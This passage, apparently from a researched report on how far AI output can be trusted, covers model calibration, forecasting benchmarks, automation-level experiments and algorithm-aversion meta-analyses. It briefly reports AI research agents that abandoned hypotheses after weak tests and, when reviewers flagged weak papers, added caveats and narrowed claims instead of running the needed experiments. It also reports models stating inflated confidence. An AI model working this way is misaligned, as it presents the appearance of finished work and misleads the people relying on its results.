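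*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful test of computing, run on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In one task, LifeEval, each model received a person's sex and current age and had to guess their age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supplied the exact chance that each guess was right. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, so even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. The models scored between 48.4% and 54.5%, so most were close to that limit. The stroke calculation is similar, because group statistics also limit what anyone can say about one patient.

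The same models did much worse on logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test, averaging 58.6% correct when guessing would give 20%. These puzzles are hard, but they are still data-level tasks. Newer models may well do better on them.

### Interpreting evidence

Few questions of interpretation have a known correct answer, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recruited the people who knew the questions best. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power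 to write a paper. The original authors then graded it as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agent software, allow an extra day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

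The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their money for model use unspent.

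The agents were also warned that the papers were weak. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and one that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running the better experiments that the papers needed. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

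Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software produced similar failures, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. The comparison with people is imprecise because the original authors had worked on their questions for months and no human researcher attempted them in six days.

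### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to grade because the outcomes eventually become known. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The toughest human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

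AI systems have improved quickly by this measure. In 2023, GPT-4 did not clearly beat a forecaster who answers 50% to everything, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). On early rounds of ForecastBench, a continually updated test, the best models scored about 0.122 even when they could see the crowd's forecast, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but described the benchmark as relatively easy.

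The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and might remain so until mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

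Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, has objected to the claim of parity. Its article *Not So Fast* makes the fair point that the superforecasters' figures come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. An earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, notes that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range and many come from databases, where AI has an advantage.

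ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median forecast hadn't beaten it either. An AI system could therefore score well on these questions largely by repeating the price.

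Live contests avoid some of these difficulties, though they are short and the human entrants vary. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI bots in each of four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with no sign that the gap was closing. Those results predate the latest systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms writes that he or she thinks AI is now close to skilled humans, but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. On clearly defined questions about the next few months, the best AI systems are probably about as good as skilled forecasters. There is much less evidence about questions whose answers are years away, including most of what a patient wants to know about a blood thinner.

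### Advising

Advice is harder to score, because a patient never sees what the other choice would have led to. But advice still depends on forecasts. To recommend a blood thinner, an AI system has to estimate what will happen to the patient with and without it.

The tournaments mostly leave out conditional forecasts like these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. Experts consulted for the article thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and would not guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

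Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Patients who take blood thinners may have more strokes than those who don't, because doctors prescribe the drugs to people at higher risk. An AI system could predict that pattern accurately and still be wrong about whether the drugs would help.

Most people consult general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude rather than the specialised systems that win forecasting contests. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the general-purpose models are about six months behind.

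### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Confidence calibration also varies with the task. Across six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found that models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether a given answer was false. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and questions about a reading passage. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Stated confidence is therefore most inflated on difficult questions, where users most need a warning.

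LifeEval shows the effect within a single task. When models had to guess the age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their chance of being right was 9.6%.

| Type of task | How confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering news questions | The assistants rarely declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions |
| Reading a passage | Underconfident |
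| Solving logic puzzles | Overconfident |
| Estimating lifespans | Reasoning models close on average, chat models overconfident |
| Interpreting research results | The agents' own reviewer rejected both papers, as did the experts |
| Forecasting | Overconfident in a 2025 test, and newer systems still are at times |
| Advising | No agreed accuracy to compare with |

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 forecasting questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most did worse than someone who used only the base rate, meaning how often such events happen.

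A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could know the answer to. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, depending on the task.

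Training explains some of this. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this tuning pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU and BBC cite, also blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because a model then scores better by guessing.

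Models seem to contain the information needed to state their confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* reports an internal signal that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal improved calibration, but chatbot users can't do this themselves.

A developer can also read confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), asking the model to state its confidence as a figure can work better for models tuned to follow instructions, though no way of asking works best everywhere. This is compatible with the damage from tuning, since the stated figure can be too high and still be a better guide than the probabilities, even when both are poor.

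Some later training may help models judge their own accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, stated 53.5% confidence on LifeEval and scored 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. The two groups also differed in size and age, so the extra reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

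The standard of correctness changes from one step to the next, so comparing these results directly does not show where AI becomes unreliable.

| Task | What researchers scored | What decided the score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing sources | Each claim and its link | An AI judge | None |
| Answering news questions | The whole answer | A journalist's rating | None |
| Estimating lifespans | Each guess | Official life tables | None, but a known best score |
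| Interpreting research results | A whole paper | The original authors | The authors' own months of work |
| Forecasting | Each probability | The event | Superforecasters, the public or other entrants |

The way AI is evaluated can change within what looks like one skill. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates AI search by whether the answer matches a known one, but scores research reports on qualities such as coverage and depth of insight. Other benchmarks use different criteria for reports.

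When people's ratings set the standard, a score has to be interpreted in light of how much those people disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. An AI reviewer that matched a committee 75% of the time would therefore agree with it about as often as a second human committee does. A score of 54% on LifeEval is close to perfect, while an AI system that got 75% of the dates in a medical record right would be useless.

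Error rates also depend on whether a study counts whole answers or individual claims. Errors accumulate across the claims in an answer as they do across the steps of a decision, so many answers can contain a serious fault even when nearly all the claims are fine. The 45% in the news study is a share of whole answers, while Onweller and colleagues counted individual claims, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

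### Does reliability fall towards judgement?

Even with those limits, the claim that AI becomes steadily less reliable as tasks move from retrieval towards judgement doesn't fit the evidence well. In a small counterexample from the news study, answers about the Myanmar death toll, which require looking up a number, had significant issues slightly more often than answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator (47% against 40%). Forecasting is a larger counterexample. It is a judgement-level task because the answer isn't known until later, and AI systems went from poor to roughly expert level at it in about three years.

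Older research on formulas also counts against the claim. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules could rival experts' predictions about people. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. An earlier review of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, found that formulas almost always equalled or beat experts.

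A formula, however, gives the same result whenever it gets the same facts, and its makers have usually fitted it to records of what happened to earlier patients, whereas a language model may weigh the same facts differently each time. The old finding shows that expert judgement can often be beaten, but each AI system still has to be tested to show that it can do so. People also had to choose which outcome each formula would predict and which facts it would use, and those choices are judgements too.

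The results for open-ended research and the weakness on conditional forecasts do support the claim. The difference between these tasks and ordinary forecasting seems to be how well people have defined success. People who write forecasting questions specify in advance what will count as a yes, and developers can run their systems on thousands of past questions and keep the changes that help. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts on AI research tasks with a fixed measure, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The agents failed when they had to decide for themselves what would answer the question. No experiment has varied this factor on its own, so the explanation is likely but not established.

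AI may do well at a task that the user can't check. For example, the method behind a five-year stroke forecast may have an excellent record with earlier patients. Citations are easy to check, and the tests suggest that checking them is often worth the effort.

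## What changes when AI recommends instead of informing

People use recommendations differently from reports, so how often they end up right depends on more than the AI system's accuracy. A system might report that the cause of the patient's old bleed has gone, or it might recommend taking the blood thinner. Either output could be wrong because the patient's record was incomplete. Experiments on automation suggest that recommendations are more likely to mislead people than reports are, although there is less evidence for this than the usual summary implies.

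### Status reports and recommendations

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury made one of the earliest comparisons between informing users and giving them recommendations. They gave some users status information, which describes the situation, and others a recommendation about how to respond. When the aid was unreliable, the users given recommendations did worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made a similar comparison with commercial pilots in a full flight simulator. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and pilots need to know which before they respond. One aid reported only where the ice was, while the other also recommended a response. As Manzey and colleagues recount, when either aid was right, pilots made considerably more correct decisions than they did without one. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly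 because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance dropped more with the aid that made recommendations, but it also dropped with the aid that only reported the ice's location.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also tested support at two levels of reliability. Their 18 participants made simulated military command decisions with four types of support, one that only gave information and three that helped with the decision. At the higher reliability level, wrong output reduced accuracy more under decision support than under information support. At the lower level, it reduced accuracy under both. People may check recommendations more carefully after seeing several bad ones, which would narrow the gap, but 18 participants are too few to be confident of that.

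Recommendations can produce better decisions overall even if they do more harm than information when the system is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people given only information are right 85% of the time when the system is right and 60% when it is wrong, while people given recommendations are right 95% and 40% of the time. Recommendations then add 10 percentage points in the first case and lose 20 in the second, so they lead to more correct decisions if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If mistakes do five times as much harm in the cases the system gets wrong, that threshold rises to about 91%. Designers therefore need to know how often the system fails and on what kinds of cases.

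### The combined evidence from 18 experiments

According to the "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but makes it worse when the automation fails. Wickens has compared this trade-off to felling trees, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens and Manzey, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation.

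The experiments measured very different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, and few reported how large their effects were. The researchers therefore worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by how well people did with them. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems. If there are no ties,

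tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means that people always did better with more automation, and −1 means that they always did worse. The researchers treated two results as tied unless they differed significantly. If people do significantly better with the most automated of three aids, and the other two don't differ significantly, then two of the three pairs have the same order for automation and performance, and the third is tied. The standard correction for ties then gives a tau of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

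The researchers averaged the taus for each measure:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | 0.291 | 0.042 |
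| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | None |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next. It fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, didn't change in four and rose in two. Performance after a breakdown also fell with more automation in five of nine experiments. The benefit of more automation while it worked was much more consistent.

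The harm seemed to be concentrated where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the average tau was 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing the action wherever a breakdown would be a serious concern. They also found no safe middle level, since every increase in automation seemed to increase both the benefit and the risk.

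### How well the numbers hold up

A ranking discards the size of an effect. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute count the same if both are statistically significant, and a real effect counts as zero if the experiment was too small to detect it.

The significance tests were also lenient. A one-tailed test looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the result goes that way. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the p-value would be about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. One-tailed tests are reasonable if nobody seriously expects the opposite result, but in 2002 Lorenz and colleagues had found that people recovered better from a breakdown after using the more automated of two aids. The finding that automation helps when it works correctly easily passes either test.

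The −0.90 result at the boundary is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers found it by searching the data afterwards for anything that might explain the differences between experiments. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin.

In one of the two studies, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, in which valves could stick or leak and sensors could fail. Some students worked without help, and the rest had one of three aids. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the repair once the student had confirmed the plan. When the aids broke down, only the students who had used the third had trouble going back to manual control. In this experiment, the harm began when the aid carried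 out the repair, one step later than the meta-analysis suggests.

The breakdown measure also records one kind of failure, in which the automation stops and people have to do the work themselves. This tests whether they have kept their skills and followed what was going on. In the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, the aid kept running and gave wrong output. None of the three contributed to the averages for breakdowns or situation awareness. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice in some other experiments, but as a sign of poor situation awareness. The −0.337 is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a patient receives a fluent, plausible and mistaken recommendation.

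The experiments disagree on whether wrong advice does more harm when it includes a recommendation. Pilots and participants in the command task lost more accuracy when it did. In the life-support experiment, students followed wrong advice about as readily whatever the degree of automation. One possible reason is that all three aids gave a diagnosis, which is already a conclusion, so none of them provided only information. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis was likely to attempt the wrong repair, whether or not the aid listed the steps. If that is right, an AI system that tells a patient the old bleed is harmless may cause much of the harm before it recommends anything.

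### Why people follow wrong output

The usual explanation is that people stop looking at the raw evidence. Someone who is told only where the ice is must still work out a response, and may notice along the way that something doesn't fit. Being given the response removes that reason to look. Onnasch and her colleagues add that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words they came up with better than words they read.

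The best evidence for this comes from earlier experiments with the same kind of life-support task, in which the researchers could see which readings people opened. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one of these experiments and 75% in another. Most of these participants tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly. Only a minority of the people who opened every reading they needed made the mistake. Checking was not especially hard, at least in the later version of the task, where two to four readings were enough to test most diagnoses. But each reading was hidden until the person clicked on it, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

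Some people who followed wrong advice had looked at the evidence. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that people follow wrong advice when they check only part of the evidence, when they see contradictory evidence but discount it, or when they look at it without taking it in. Easier access to the patient's record would help with incomplete checking, but it would not help a patient who has read about a second bleed and decided that the AI must have allowed for it.

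McGuirl and Sarter argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that part of the problem is that operators usually know only how reliable a system is overall, which gives them little help in deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. This may explain why pilots ignored the feel of the aircraft. If an aid is nearly always right, trusting it over one's own senses can seem sensible.

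People don't always check less when they hand over more of a task. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people whose aid acted on its own unless they vetoed it in time spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. They may have been more careful because the aid could make a repair automatically. However, the two groups worked under different time pressure and the participants improved a good deal with practice, so the cause isn't clear.

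### Does the trade-off appear in real work?

Most participants in these experiments were students who had just learned the task. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may predict what happens in simple work, but argue that designers of complex systems shouldn't rely on such results.

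Those four experiments offer little support for the trade-off. Three measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect either. However, two were tiny, with six participants in one and three for each level of automation in the other. The meta-analysis also scored every non-significant result as zero.

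The fourth was Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists it only as evidence that automation improves routine performance, because the meta-analysis had recorded nothing else from it. But the experiment tested qualified pilots in a realistic simulator, and a wrong recommendation hurt their performance more than a wrong status report did. So at least one good experiment with experts supports the trade-off for wrong advice.

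Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the idea themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, with several levels of help from a computer system. The crews' situation awareness rose as the system did more, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

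Wickens had defended the general approach in 2017, but that article dealt with Kaber's doubts about its use in design. The direct reply to the nuclear study came in 2020, when Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was in a valve of the plant, and the computer system itself never broke down or gave wrong advice.
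- The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings mattered, which they could know without knowing whether a given valve was open or closed.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- There were only eight crews, possibly too few to show an effect on performance after a failure.
- The researchers didn't measure routine performance, so they couldn't compare it with performance after a failure.

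The objection about the valve matters most. An aid that works properly while a valve sticks might well help the crew deal with the valve, so the study doesn't show what happens when the aid is wrong. The objection about sample size has some force, because eight crews were enough to reveal a rise in situation awareness but could easily have missed a modest loss of performance. The operators' ratings deserve some weight, but people can feel less involved without performing worse.

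Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still concluded that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking. Wickens and colleagues also call its application to real work an open issue, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Nobody has shown that experts in complex jobs cope worse with a breakdown after using more automation, but a single study with eight crews is too little evidence to rule it out.

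### From cockpits to language models

How well these results apply to language models depends on the kind of failure. If a chatbot goes offline, a doctor who has stopped reading records may struggle, but the more common danger is a wrong answer that looks normal. The experiments on wrong advice match that danger most closely, but there are far fewer than 18 of them.

Checking a chatbot's recommendation is also different because the evidence and the conclusion often come from the same system. A pilot given a wrong recommendation could feel the aircraft move, and a student could open a gauge that the aid didn't control. If a chatbot overlooked a second bleed, its summary of the record will probably omit it too. In slides published by NASA, Wickens argues that transparency can reduce the harm from highly automated systems because it supports situation awareness. An instrument reading can provide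 that transparency. A language model's account of its own evidence is more output from the same system, so a patient would have to open the original record to get the same protection.

In some ways the patient is better off than the pilot, because a patient deciding about a blood thinner can usually take a day to read the record or ask a doctor. Pilots have to deal with icing while flying the aircraft, and most of the laboratory experiments also gave participants other tasks to do at the same time. But patients may not use the extra time, since many people turn to a chatbot to save time.

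The designers of a cockpit aid decide whether it makes recommendations. A chatbot user can ask for only the evidence, but the answer may still include a view about what to do, and a summary can favour one option without naming it. Asking a chatbot only for information therefore doesn't ensure that its answer is only information support.

The experiments dealt mostly with questions that had correct answers, such as whether ice was on the wing or the tailplane, or which valve was stuck, so the researchers could tell when an aid had misled someone. None of them measured how often people accept a recommendation that is factually correct but doesn't fit their values.

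## Where people trust AI more and where they trust it less

In most of the automation experiments, the researchers decided whether participants got an aid. Chatbot users decide for themselves, and their willingness to consult an AI system varies a good deal with the task. It depends partly on what the task seems to require, which can differ from what the system does well.

### Objective and subjective tasks

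Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, ran four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. People trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective (open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition) than for tasks that seemed objective (based on measurable facts). This resembles the distinction between judgement-level and data-level tasks, but it concerns how people perceive a task rather than whether anyone can check the answer.

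Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the research, describes two field studies. The first used four Facebook adverts, which offered dating or financial advice from a person or an algorithm. People clicked more often on the dating advert when the advice came from a person, but the source made no difference for financial advice. The second study used two adverts for algorithmic dating advice. One included the claim that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best guide to choosing a partner, and that advert drew more clicks.

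Clicking on an advert is real behaviour, but it doesn't show that people would follow the advice. The added sentence may have attracted people by claiming that the method works, as well as by making dating seem more objective. Either way, the change of wording made people more interested in the advice without giving them any evidence about this particular algorithm.

Castelo and colleagues concluded that people wrongly believe algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann's *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a short article for managers, recommends showing customers evidence that an algorithm outperforms people, or explaining that algorithms can detect and understand emotions. Evidence of performance helps customers judge how reliable the algorithm is, but the explanation about emotions could persuade them to accept a bad algorithm as easily as a good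 one.

### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, proposes instead that people prefer AI to humans only if they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. The researchers combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

They measured preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive d favours AI. The average d was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If responses follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

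MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that a group of coders, rather than the participants in the 163 studies, rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task called for a personal approach. The coders' ratings stand in for the participants' own views, which may differ. The article gives the example of software that ranks job applications. A recruiter may see this as impersonal work that AI does better, while an applicant sees it as highly personal. A single rating for the task would hide that disagreement.

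The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for the four combinations of ratings. These are the figures after the researchers removed eight outlying effect sizes:

| AI seems more capable? | Personal treatment seems necessary? | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
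| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The prediction interval is the range in which the effect should fall in 80% of similar settings. The interval in the first row includes zero, so people would prefer a human in some settings even when both conditions hold. People seem about as averse to AI when one condition fails as when both do, although the second row comes from only 14 samples.

According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They are reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films because these tasks seem personal, although MIT Sloan says AI has proved at least as good as people at both.

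The supplement also tested whether people prefer AI for analytical work. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision settings from 1 to 6 on how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. Tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and little personal treatment had an average d of −0.20, a slight preference for humans. Emotion made little difference. Where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.18 for more emotional tasks and 0.07 for less emotional ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. Where it seemed less capable, the average was −0.50 for more emotional tasks and −0.53 for less emotional ones.

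These results don't directly contradict Castelo and colleagues, because a task can be analytical without being objective. Choosing a treatment, for example, takes a lot of reasoning, but there may be no agreed answer. The results do suggest that people don't hand work over to AI just because it is analytical.

### How aversion has changed

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). The 95% prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78 (results page, *Descriptive Statistics*), which spans strong aversion to AI and strong preference for it. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

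It is also weak evidence for a general divide between objective and subjective tasks. The average effect size was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Only 69 of the effect sizes came from subjective tasks, so a modest difference could still exist.

Aversion was much smaller in recent studies:

| Period | All responses | Judgements of performance or competence | Feelings | Behavioural responses |
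|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | None reported |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the latest period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans but still responded to it a little less favourably in other ways. The first two rows together cover only 43 effect sizes. Later studies also tested different tasks and kinds of AI, so the trend doesn't prove that people changed their minds about the same thing. The newest studies date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who have used chatbots for years.

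On average, people were averse to AI when researchers compared it with a human expert (d = −0.27) but showed almost no preference when the comparison was with a non-expert (d = 0.01). They were also more averse to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05). By field, average d ranged from −0.80 in transport to −0.12 in operations and management, with −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.19 in healthcare.

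The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most aversion, with an effect size of −0.83. That figure deserves little weight, because only 13 of the 440 effect sizes in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis came from studies that called the AI a robot.

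### Experiments that found no aversion

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. Everyone in each task received the same advice, an average of many earlier guesses, but they told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When guessing someone's weight from a photograph, participants moved on average 45% of the way towards the advice if told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if told it came from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for predictions of how a stranger would rate a possible date.

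Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the advice that came from people.

Logg's dating result seems to conflict with the Facebook study, in which people preferred dating advice from a person. This may be because Logg's participants were predicting a stranger's tastes, whereas the Facebook adverts offered help with the reader's own love life, where personal treatment matters more. It may also be because Logg's participants received the advice without having to seek it out. No experiment has separated these explanations.

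In another experiment, where participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. The researchers had described the algorithm as a sophisticated model built by experienced analysts, while the other participant had no special expertise. This fits the finding by Zehnle and colleagues that aversion to algorithms disappears when the human alternative is not an expert. Participants also had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and seeing one can make people less willing to use it.

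People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still underuse it. Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that their advice came either from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates or from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. By the researchers' standard, they should have given the algorithm's advice a weight of 1, because their own guess would add almost nothing to an average of 314.

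Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. They relied on an algorithm's advice less than members of the public did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

In a more recent experiment using answers from chatbots, Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each right verdict. Some participants got objective questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got subjective ones about policy or uncertain outcomes. Everyone given the same set of questions saw the same answers, but some were told the answers came from economists, some were told they came from AI chatbots, and some were told nothing about the source.

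Participants did not favour the economists on either set of questions, but each group that saw a source had fewer than 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a small preference. For the objective questions, Antoniou also tested whether the two sources were practically equivalent. The score was the number of answers accepted minus the number rejected, and the test treated differences of up to 1.5 points as negligible. That is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point difference in how often people accepted the answers.

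The subjective questions may also have been less subjective than the name suggests. Each had an answer that at least 70% of academic economists agreed on, so none depended purely on values. Participants could also read each answer and judge it on its merits, which people can't do when they are choosing whom to ask.

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) report three experiments in which 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. The researchers varied how much control participants would keep and how much they stood to gain. Both factors affected the choices, though their relative importance differed between the two settings, and there was little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. Someone who rejects an AI system may therefore be objecting to losing control rather than doubting its accuracy.

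### What people say and what they do

These studies measured different things, which makes it harder to compare them:

| Study | What it measured | Stated preference or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues | Trust and reliance in the lab, clicks on adverts in the field | Both |
| Qin and colleagues | Attitudes and actions across 163 studies | Both |
| Zehnle and colleagues | Mostly feelings, opinions and intentions, with 67 of 440 effect sizes from behaviour | Mostly stated |
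| Logg and colleagues | Revised estimates and choices that affected a bonus | Behaviour |
| Antoniou | Paid verdicts on answers | Behaviour |
| Schaap and colleagues | Choices between described decision-makers | Stated |

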